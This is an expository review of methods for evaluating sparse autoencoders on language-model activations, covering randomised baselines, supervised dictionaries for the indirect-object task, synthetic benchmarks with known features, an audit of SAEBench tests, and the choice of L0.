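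High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The control's latents had consistently high entropy because they fired on many unrelated tokens. A latent that fires on many different tokens and also has an accurate description is better evidence that the model has learned something, since the random models produced few such latents and the control's descriptions were no better than guesses. However, some learned features concern a single word, and their low entropy would count against them.

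The random models scored high here, but in the chess study coverage was far lower for a random model than for a trained one. Heap and colleagues attribute this difference to concepts in language often being rare and tied to particular words, whereas a chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. The scoring probably matters too, because the chess list fixes the concepts in advance. A latent that detects part of a move's notation gets little credit on that list unless it also tracks the board, whereas "fires on the letter N" would be a good description under autointerp.

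Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and used one language model to write the descriptions. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In an earlier title, they claimed that sparse autoencoders "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the current title is about the metrics. The narrower claim fits their evidence better, because the entropy results show that two dictionaries with very different latents can have the same average score.

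### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps the random direction it started with. The encoder, which decides when the latent fires, can still learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction can change, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder can learn freely.
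- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activations, and only the decoder learns.

The experiments used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with two main types of autoencoder. BatchTopK is like TopK but fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed to fire. According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on autointerp (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

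These three comparisons use two different baselines, the soft-frozen decoder for autointerp and RAVEL and the frozen decoder for sparse probing. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, are more mixed.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
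| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained autoencoder, and did far worse on RAVEL. The variance results were almost the same with JumpReLU, where the frozen decoder explained 58% and the trained autoencoder 85%. The soft-frozen decoder came closest overall, but its directions were only partly random.

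Soft-frozen latents must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but this leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn towards it until their cosine is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}$, or 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 ($1/\sqrt{2304}$), so the latent's cosine with the feature can be about 29 times what is typical for a random direction.

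Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond chance. But the calculation shows only that the decoder can't match a feature exactly. It can still learn directions that are each partly a feature and partly random, though the random parts add to the reconstruction error.

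The researchers also tried tighter limits. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. They describe the sparse probing and RAVEL scores as largely stable, but the drop in RAVEL suggests that letting latents move does help. Even at 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

They chose the soft-frozen baseline because ordinary training seemed to behave similarly. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they had started. This is good evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well before its directions have moved far. The directions were compared only over the first tenth of training, so the result doesn't show where they end up.

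Autointerp depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder's directions. The soft-frozen autoencoder has a fully trained encoder, which makes its high average score less surprising: 0.88 in the text (0.87 in the abstract), against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. The frozen encoder is a better random control for autointerp, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. So autointerp did separate trained firing patterns from random ones here. But the fact that so many random projections scored above 0.7 is a reason not to read much into a single well-described latent.

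Sparse probing also depends on when latents fire and how strongly. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this problem in their image study. The gap between trained autoencoders and the best baseline was usually wider at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. For BatchTopK at that layer, the trained autoencoder scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76 with one latent, and 0.90 and 0.83 with five.

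On RAVEL, an edit that has no effect would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 at layer 12, so its improvement over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's.

At the other two layers, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. One of the Llama baselines explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL. The edits therefore probably barely worked for any of the autoencoders at these layers, so the similar scores are weak evidence that random parts do as well as learned ones.

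The researchers ran each version three times and tested whether the trained autoencoders were better. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three runs each, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so the nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. The autointerp scores come from a single run, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is more than chance variation.

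The first version of the abstract, from February 2026, concluded that sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", which also relied on an experiment with artificial data. The current version describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments on real models support this more modest conclusion, though some only partly, because explained variance separated every baseline from the trained autoencoders.

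Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs where possible and report the gap for each metric separately. This would take less computing time than most of the alternatives, as each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. It would also help to report which baseline scores best on each metric, because a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder test different things. Heap and colleagues also recommend routinely comparing against randomised models. This comparison tests whether a score requires the language model to have learned anything, which cannot be tested by changing the autoencoder.

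### Structure in the text and structure in the model

The random transformers raise a more general worry, that latents may be interpretable because they reflect patterns in the text, whether or not the model computes with those patterns as units. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes a version of this argument. Bushnaq thinks many people conclude that if each feature can be read from the activations with a linear projection, then the activations are a sum of all the features' directions, but that is an extra assumption. His counterexample is a language model with a thousand features for different animals, each rarely active and linearly readable.

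To see how the claims can come apart, imagine a model that draws any animal a user asks for. Its early layers convert the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers use only these numbers to draw the picture. With $u_j$ for the direction of attribute $j$ and $a_j$ for its value, the activation is

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j u_j$$

An autoencoder trained on requests for drawings of a thousand animals could learn a latent for each of the 50 attributes, but it would need up to 50 active latents per drawing. It could instead learn a latent for each animal, whose direction is the sum of the directions of that animal's attributes. The sparsity penalty favours this second solution because it needs only one active latent per drawing, and it could reconstruct the activations perfectly if every drawing of the same animal had the same attributes.

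The resulting "giraffe" latent would get a perfect autointerp score. It would even pass a simple causal test, because replacing another animal's direction with the giraffe direction would set all 50 attributes correctly and make the model draw a giraffe. But the later layers have no separate unit for giraffes. Given suitable attribute values, they might draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none, and no one could predict that from a list of animals. This is the same problem as Apollo Research's blue square, on a larger scale.

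One reply is that a language model, unlike a program that only draws animals, also has to deal with Latin grammar, computer code and political opinions, but rarely all at once. Animal attributes would be irrelevant to most text, so they would be sparse over the whole training set even if many were active together in a passage about giraffes. A dictionary also has a limited number of latents. Using a thousand of them for animals when 50 would be enough leaves fewer for everything else, so the autoencoder might do better overall by learning the attributes.

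This reply weakens the argument, but how much depends on the dictionary. An autoencoder with few latents saves many of them by representing 50 attributes instead of a thousand animals. That saving matters less with millions of latents, because the autoencoder then has room for separate latents for giraffes, fat giraffes and baby giraffes. The limit on active latents also favors these specific latents over attributes, since a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 32 couldn't activate all 50 attributes at once.

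Another reply is that patterns in the text and units in the model should often be the same. A language model is trained to predict text, and learning which things tend to occur together improves its predictions. If texts about giraffes have a lot in common, training favors forming a concept of giraffes. This seems likely for many common concepts. But a model can also predict text about giraffes by combining broader attributes, so the usefulness of a concept doesn't show that the model stores it as a unit.

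The random transformers show that simple patterns in the text, such as a particular word, can be enough to produce latents with good descriptions. Heap and colleagues point out that such latents might still be faithful to the model, since a random network performs a basic computation when it preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input. However, the network did not learn that computation. For more abstract latents, the low entropy in random models suggests that patterns in the text are usually not enough, and that training has to bring together different words with related meanings. A well-described abstract latent in a late layer is therefore reasonable evidence that the model has learned to group those texts. It isn't evidence that later layers use the group as a unit, because the "giraffe" latent would meet the same standard.

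To tell the two apart, researchers could change one attribute at a time. If they increased only furriness and the model drew an otherwise normal giraffe with thick fur, that would be evidence that the later layers use furriness separately. But they would first need a direction for furriness, and a dictionary of animal latents doesn't include one.

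## Tests on tasks and data where the true features are known

Random controls can show that a score is too easy to get, but not that a particular dictionary is right. To show that, researchers need a case where they already know the features. Some have used a narrow task that a language model performs in a way they largely understand, and others have built artificial activations from features they chose.

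### A reference dictionary for one kind of sentence

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model gets about 91% of their test sentences right. Wang and others had already traced how it does this. Some of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads pass on which name was repeated and where it appeared, and later heads use this information to copy "Mary" instead of "John".

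This account suggests describing each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues assume that a head's activation is the average activation plus one vector for the value of each attribute:

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{object = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{order = object first}}$$

To get the vector for Mary as the indirect object, the researchers average the activations over all sentences where Mary has that role, then subtract $\bar{x}$, the average over all sentences. The attributes vary independently, so Mary's sentences contain the same mixture of repeated names and orders as the whole set, and the subtraction leaves only Mary's contribution. If the activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, its vectors shrink towards zero as the number of sentences grows, and the researchers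 used 20,000. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary, meaning one computed from labels. It describes each activation with three entries whose meaning the researchers know in advance.

They then test autoencoders on the same task and compare them with the supervised dictionary. To test approximation, they replace the activations with the reconstructions and measure how much more likely the model still is to predict "Mary" than "John". They also subtract the reconstruction from the activations, leaving only the error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the model should do as badly as it does when every activation is replaced with the average.

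To test control, they try to change one attribute, such as the name of the indirect object. The ideal result is the prediction that the model makes when it receives the real activations from a sentence with the new name. With the supervised dictionary, they subtract one vector and add another, and the model's prediction agreed with the ideal one over 80% of the time in every part of the model they tested. (For the repeated name this is less impressive, because the predictions often agreed without any edit.)

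An autoencoder has no labelled entry for Mary. The researchers therefore search for at most $k$ latents to remove or add that bring the activation $x$ as close as possible to $x'$, the activation for the changed sentence:

$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in R} z_i \hat{d}_i + \sum_{i \in A} z'_i \hat{d}_i - x' \Big\rVert$$

Here $R$ is the set of latents they remove, and $A$ is the set they add from the changed sentence. The search can pick different latents for each sentence, so a dictionary's score doesn't drop just because it divides up the names in an unexpected way.

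The interpretability test matches each latent to the description that gives it the highest F1. The possible descriptions include combinations, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first", and groups of up to ten names.

Makelov and colleagues trained some autoencoders on the task's own sentences and others on ordinary web text. The task-trained autoencoders approximated the activations less well than the supervised dictionary, and the web-trained ones did notably worse still. Up to six changes made with the task-trained autoencoders could reverse the order of the names and, to a small extent, change the indirect object. With the web-trained autoencoders, it often took 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, and by then an edit sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

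As a control, the researchers also trained autoencoders on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. These were much worse at editing than ordinary task-trained autoencoders, so learning the directions on the task does improve the test score. But the web-trained autoencoders, the kind most researchers use, did only about as well as the ones with random directions.

Some of these failures came from poor training. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* describes the original tests as mostly exploratory, with no attempt to optimize the autoencoders. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024) reports that, after a wider search for good settings, autoencoders trained on the task's sentences were nearly as good as the supervised dictionary at editing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in the conference version of their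 paper, conclude that newer types such as Gated and TopK autoencoders are competitive with supervised features.

The revision counts in favour of the test as well as the autoencoders, because the test detected improvements that came from better methods, and the quality of the edits correlated with L0 and, less strongly, with loss recovered. However, a few sentence templates about two people are much easier for an autoencoder to handle than text from across the web.

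### Occlusion and over-splitting

Knowing the attributes also let Makelov and colleagues see how their task-trained autoencoders failed. One attention head's activations contain both the indirect object and the repeated name. The model uses both, since removing either one changes its preference for the right name by a similar amount. In what the researchers call occlusion, the autoencoders reliably learned latents for individual indirect objects but very few for individual repeated names, across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties.

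They noticed that the supervised vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. To test whether this mattered, they subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what remained. As they subtracted more, more of the repeated names got a latent. A toy model with random directions of the same lengths behaved similarly. A dictionary can therefore lack a feature because another feature in the same activations is a little larger, even if the language model relies on both. Someone who didn't know to check for the repeated name would see only that the dictionary had successfully learned latents for the indirect objects.

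Over-splitting is roughly the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two possible values, so two latents would be enough, but the autoencoders often used ten or more. Each fired on a small and mostly separate group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Autoencoders with different random starts or different training sentences produced similar latents more often than chance would explain, so the splitting wasn't just an accident of training.

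Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with points drawn from two round clouds. An autoencoder with enough suitably placed random latents gets a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, whatever the strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. The loss itself therefore rewards splitting. They also point out that splitting needn't be a mistake, since the order of the names may not be part of the sparsest description of what the model represents, however natural it seems to us.

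### How human hypotheses return

A supervised dictionary is a list of concepts that people chose, with a vector for each one. Unlike with an ordinary list, researchers can check whether it fits the model. Makelov and colleagues tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third names, which also sounds natural. The resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly, so they could reject that way of describing the sentences.

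A good fit doesn't single out one list, though. The researchers also tried a dictionary with no separate entry for order, in which "Mary as indirect object, coming first" and "Mary as indirect object, coming second" have different vectors. It gave almost the same reconstructions as the original. The two names simply take on half of the order vector each:

$$\big(u_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2} u_{\text{order}}\big) + \big(u_{\text{John}} + \tfrac{1}{2} u_{\text{order}}\big) = u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

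Other dictionaries could score worse against a list of concepts and still be nearly as useful. Makelov and colleagues imagine one in which each latent stands for a pair of names and every name belongs to two pairs. The model's representation of "Mary" would then be the sum of "Mary or Anna" and "Mary or Ruth". If the names are equally common, each of these latents has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for Mary, so its F1 is only 0.67. But one could still replace Mary with another name by changing a few latents.

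The control test is fair to this dictionary because it doesn't require any latent to stand for a single name. But it measures control over only the three listed attributes. If GPT-2 also represents whether the sentence describes an argument or a shopping trip, neither the supervised dictionary nor the tests would show whether an autoencoder had learned that. The attributes came from Wang and others' analysis of this one task in a small model. No comparable analysis exists for most of what a large language model does.

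### Building activations from 16,384 known features

With artificial data, researchers don't have to guess the attributes. In SynthSAEBench, the rules that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to imitate language work as follows:

1. The program gives each of the 16,384 features a random direction, then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce their overlap.
2. It gives each feature a base frequency. The frequencies fall along a long-tailed curve from 40% of samples to 0.05%.
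3. For each sample, it draws one random number per feature, and the feature fires if the number passes a threshold that matches its frequency. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
4. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. They form 128 trees, in which each feature has four more specific ones below it, down to three levels. A specific feature can fire only if the one above it does, and only one of the four can fire at a time.
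5. It draws the strengths, making specific features stronger when their general feature is strong, and adds up the directions.

The researchers compare an autoencoder with the truth in two ways. The direction match pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. With $n$ latents and $m(j)$ for the feature paired with latent $j$,

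$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\hat{d}_j \cdot d_{m(j)}\big|$$

The firing F1 measures how well each latent's firings match those of the true feature closest to it in direction. A latent can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it points in exactly the right direction but fires twice as often as it should, its direction match is 1, while its precision is at most 0.5 and its F1 at most 0.67. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, every type of autoencoder got a better direction match and a worse F1.

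They recommend testing autoencoders with 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have far fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The chess study found a similar gap between latents and probes, but the model in that study may not have used the listed concepts as units. Here the targets are the true features by construction, so the autoencoders are losing information that a linear method can recover.

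### Better reconstruction without the true features

Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the highest explained variance in these experiments but poor direction matches and F1 scores. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once, while Matching Pursuit selects them one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

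To find out where the extra explained variance came from, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this made reconstruction worse for every type of autoencoder except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance went up while its direction match and F1 went down. They conclude that Matching Pursuit autoencoders exploit the accidental overlap between features.

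The five directions of the pentagon in two dimensions show how this could work. Any arrow lies within 36 degrees of one of the five. Matching Pursuit subtracts the arrow's component along that direction, which leaves a remainder at right angles to it and within 18 degrees of another of the five. Two steps therefore reproduce about 97% of the arrow's squared length in the worst case, even if the arrow is pure noise. In a crowded space, fitting the remainder is easy, so a good fit is weak evidence of which features were present.

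Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap between how well autoencoders reconstruct the data and how well they recover the true features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

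| | All features equally frequent | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7% to 9% recovered |

With uneven frequencies, all four types had an explained variance of about 0.71, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. With equal frequencies, the three types that recovered almost none of the features still explained about two thirds of the variance.

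The features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, and almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were among the most frequent. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, 8% of the features would account for about 55% of all firings, and 43% would account for about 99%. Measured this way, TopK missed very few firings, although it missed more than half of the features. The other three types missed a lot of both.

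The data are also unusually crowded. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because real dictionaries often have about 32 latents per dimension, but the number of active features per dimension matters too. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the accidental reading along an inactive feature's direction is typically about 0.45 ($\sqrt{20/100}$). Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would give a reading above 1, the strength of a feature that is really active. In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the typical accidental reading is only 0.21 of a real one, so usually no inactive feature would look as strong as an active one.

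TopK found nearly all the features when they were equally frequent, so the crowding doesn't make the task impossible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit of 20 latents per sample leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average number. This is plausible but a little surprising, because the true number of active features varied between samples, which should suit a limit on the average better.

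### Auditing the benchmark

Known features can also show whether the usual tests reward the right thing. Chanin checked this for SAEBench, the suite he helped Karvonen and colleagues develop. He examined six tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five.

He began with noise. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores had to come from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders that someone has tested once each have to differ by more than about

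$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having only five runs from which to estimate $s$.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, standard version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
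| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's overall score varies less between runs than its two parts do. Each part varies by about 0.02, but they move in opposite directions, so their average hardly changes.

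Chanin then followed four quite different autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Autointerp, RAVEL's overall score and both versions of sparse probing improved during training. Spurious correlation removal got worse for two of the four at its standard setting of 10 latents. Targeted probe perturbation improved at 10 latents but got worse for all four when the test removed 50 or more latents.

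Chanin takes a score that falls during training as a clear sign that the test is faulty, because it implies that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. This is reasonable but not conclusive. Training improves reconstruction and sparsity, but the Matching Pursuit results show that better reconstruction can come with worse features, so scores on a perfect test of features might also fall during some kinds of training. The evidence against the two tests is stronger where the true features are known.

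Most of the tests could not reliably detect small differences between autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starts, and calculated 34 scores for each. Only seven scores separated the variants by clearly more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were the newer version of sparse probing with one and five latents and RAVEL's overall score. On the standard one-latent version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each of the three random starts. Comparing two similar designs with a single run would therefore mostly measure noise. The most precise measures are also of limited help, because Matching Pursuit does best on them.

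### Do the tests track the truth?

To compare the tests with the truth, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data, five types at seven L0 levels each. He then rebuilt three of the tests for artificial data. For sparse probing, each input is labeled by whether a certain feature, or a combination such as "feature 12 or feature 123", is firing. For targeted probe perturbation, four features with the same parent replace the four professions. For spurious correlation removal, a pair of features from different trees replaces profession and gender. He ranked the 35 autoencoders by each test and by each of the two truth scores. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

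| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

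Sparse probing tracks the direction match fairly well. It tracks firing F1 less well because the probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so weak firing on the wrong inputs barely lowers the probing score. The test's main weakness is that it saturates. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, while their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore useful for identifying a bad dictionary, but not for distinguishing a fairly good one from a much better one.

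At its standard setting of 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the direction match and a strongly negative one with firing F1, so autoencoders whose latents fired at the right times tended to get lower scores. The test correlated better with the direction match (0.42 at the same setting) when Chanin used features too rare for the autoencoders to be expected to learn. He suspects that the test partly measures how latents mix learned and unlearned features.

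At 10 latents, spurious correlation removal ranks the "perfect oracle", Chanin's dictionary of true features, below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Without the oracle, the test looks acceptable at this setting. The oracle may rank low because the test removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary might represent the unwanted feature with a single latent, so the other nine removed would represent something else, perhaps including the feature that the classifier needs. That would also help explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes hundreds of latents.

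This test's results also changed when Chanin altered the artificial data. Its correlation with the direction match was 0.90 when features varied more in strength and −0.10 when they fired more often. He trained only five autoencoders for each variation, so a few swaps in their ranking would change the rank correlation a lot. But the test's failure to identify a perfect dictionary doesn't depend on these small samples.

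The variations also revealed a problem with sparse probing. In the original data, its scores for rare features outside the dictionary's expected range were barely correlated with the dictionary's quality, as they should be. When features fired more often, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Chanin attributes this to probes detecting a missing feature through other latents that tend to fire with it. A successful probe on a few latents therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the feature.

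Chanin recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation to compare autoencoders. This weakens some of the SAEBench results, such as the finding that wider dictionaries are worse at removing spurious correlations. His comparison with the true features can't show whether any of the tests reward a dictionary for containing more of them, because all 35 autoencoders had the same width.

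### Tests that need real language

Autointerp and RAVEL have no equivalent on artificial data. Autointerp needs texts for a language model to read, but the artificial activations are only sums of numbered directions. RAVEL needs a language model that can continue from the changed activations, and the artificial setup has no such model. Researchers could invent a sentence for every combination of features, but the test would then depend on those sentences.

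Chanin could still check these tests on a real model by deliberately damaging autoencoders. He shuffled the decoder of a working autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent fired at the same times as before but had another latent's direction.

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random encoder with the same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
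| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffled autoencoder is useless for reconstructing or editing activations, yet it scores as highly as the original on sparse probing and autointerp because neither uses the decoder. RAVEL and spurious correlation removal detect the damage, so RAVEL seems like a useful complement to sparse probing. However, detecting gross damage is much easier than ranking good dictionaries correctly, and nobody has been able to test RAVEL against known features.

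### Does artificial data assume the theory under test?

The researchers built these datasets so that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Whether language models represent things this way is one of the main open questions about sparse autoencoders. Real models may have features that form circles, as the days of the week seem to, or dense activity that isn't a sparse sum of anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. They add that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic, and that real models may contain things no one has thought to imitate. A high score on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder will find the features of a real model.

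They reply that the benchmark is a minimum standard. Autoencoders assume sparse sums of fixed directions, so if they fail when this assumption is exactly true, there is little reason to expect them to succeed when it is only roughly true. The benchmark's features are directions, so an F1 of 0.88 can't be explained by saying that they aren't, which is a common defense when autoencoders do badly on language models.

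This reply works only if the artificial data are no harder than a language model's activations in other respects, which isn't guaranteed. The artificial directions are random, whereas a language model learns its directions and can arrange them to limit interference. An autoencoder might separate features more easily when they are arranged this way, as in the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, than when their directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues' data are probably harder than a language model's activations in at least one way, since so many features are active in so few dimensions.

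The choice of data also affects which autoencoders look best. Matryoshka autoencoders lead on SynthSAEBench but are among the three types that recovered few features in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The data in those tests have no hierarchy, which nested Matryoshka dictionaries are meant to handle. Both results may be right for their own data, and which one applies to a language model depends on how hierarchical the model's features are.

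Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is realistic enough because it reproduces several results from real models. Matryoshka autoencoders find good latents despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit does the reverse, and labelled probes beat both. This is good evidence that the artificial data share something important with real activations. But the results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit come partly from SAEBench, so using the artificial data to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular.

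The circularity matters more for the tests that passed the audit than for those that failed. Sparse probing is accurate on artificial data, but concluding that it is also accurate in a language model requires assuming that real features are similar to artificial ones. The case against the spurious correlation removal test doesn't require that assumption, because a reliable test should rank a perfect dictionary first wherever one exists, and this test ranks it behind 11 flawed ones.

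## Choosing sparsity and dictionary size without known features

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its L0 and its width. Researchers know the right values for artificial data such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench because they chose the features themselves. Nobody knows them for a layer of a language model, so researchers usually train autoencoders with several settings and compare how well they reconstruct the activations.

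### Plotting reconstruction against L0

Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0. Each autoencoder is a point, each training method produces a curve, and researchers prefer the method with the lower curve. Gao and colleagues used such a plot to show that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at the same L0. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes its curves as a Pareto front, meaning a set of trade-offs where reducing the error requires raising L0.

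This plot compares methods at a given L0, but it doesn't show which L0 to use. One common answer is to pick the elbow, the point after which extra active latents reduce the error much less. But the curve may have no real elbow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, and putting some typical settings into it gives these values (1 is the error from always predicting the average activation):

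| Active latents | Error with 1 million latents | Error with 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Each doubling of the number of active latents (L0) reduces the error by 10% to 13%, so no value of L0 stands out. The curve still appears to have an elbow on linear axes, but the elbow's position depends on the range plotted. Even a sharp elbow would show only where extra latents reduce the error too little to justify the lost sparsity, which needn't be where the number of active latents matches the number of active features.

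### Training with too low an L0

In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that autoencoders trained with a different value learn the wrong features. They tested this on artificial data whose features are all at right angles, so overlap between features couldn't be the cause.

Their smallest example has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, and there are no other correlations. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

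The researchers then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible with BatchTopK because it fixes only the average number of active latents. They started this autoencoder from the correct dictionary, so any error had to come from training. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0's direction, but none of one another's. When the researchers made feature 0 less likely to occur with the others, these latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. When there was no correlation, the latents stayed correct.

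Negative mixing could be a serious problem in a language model because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because texts about one seldom mention the other.

Their larger example has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it again learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correct latents. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong.

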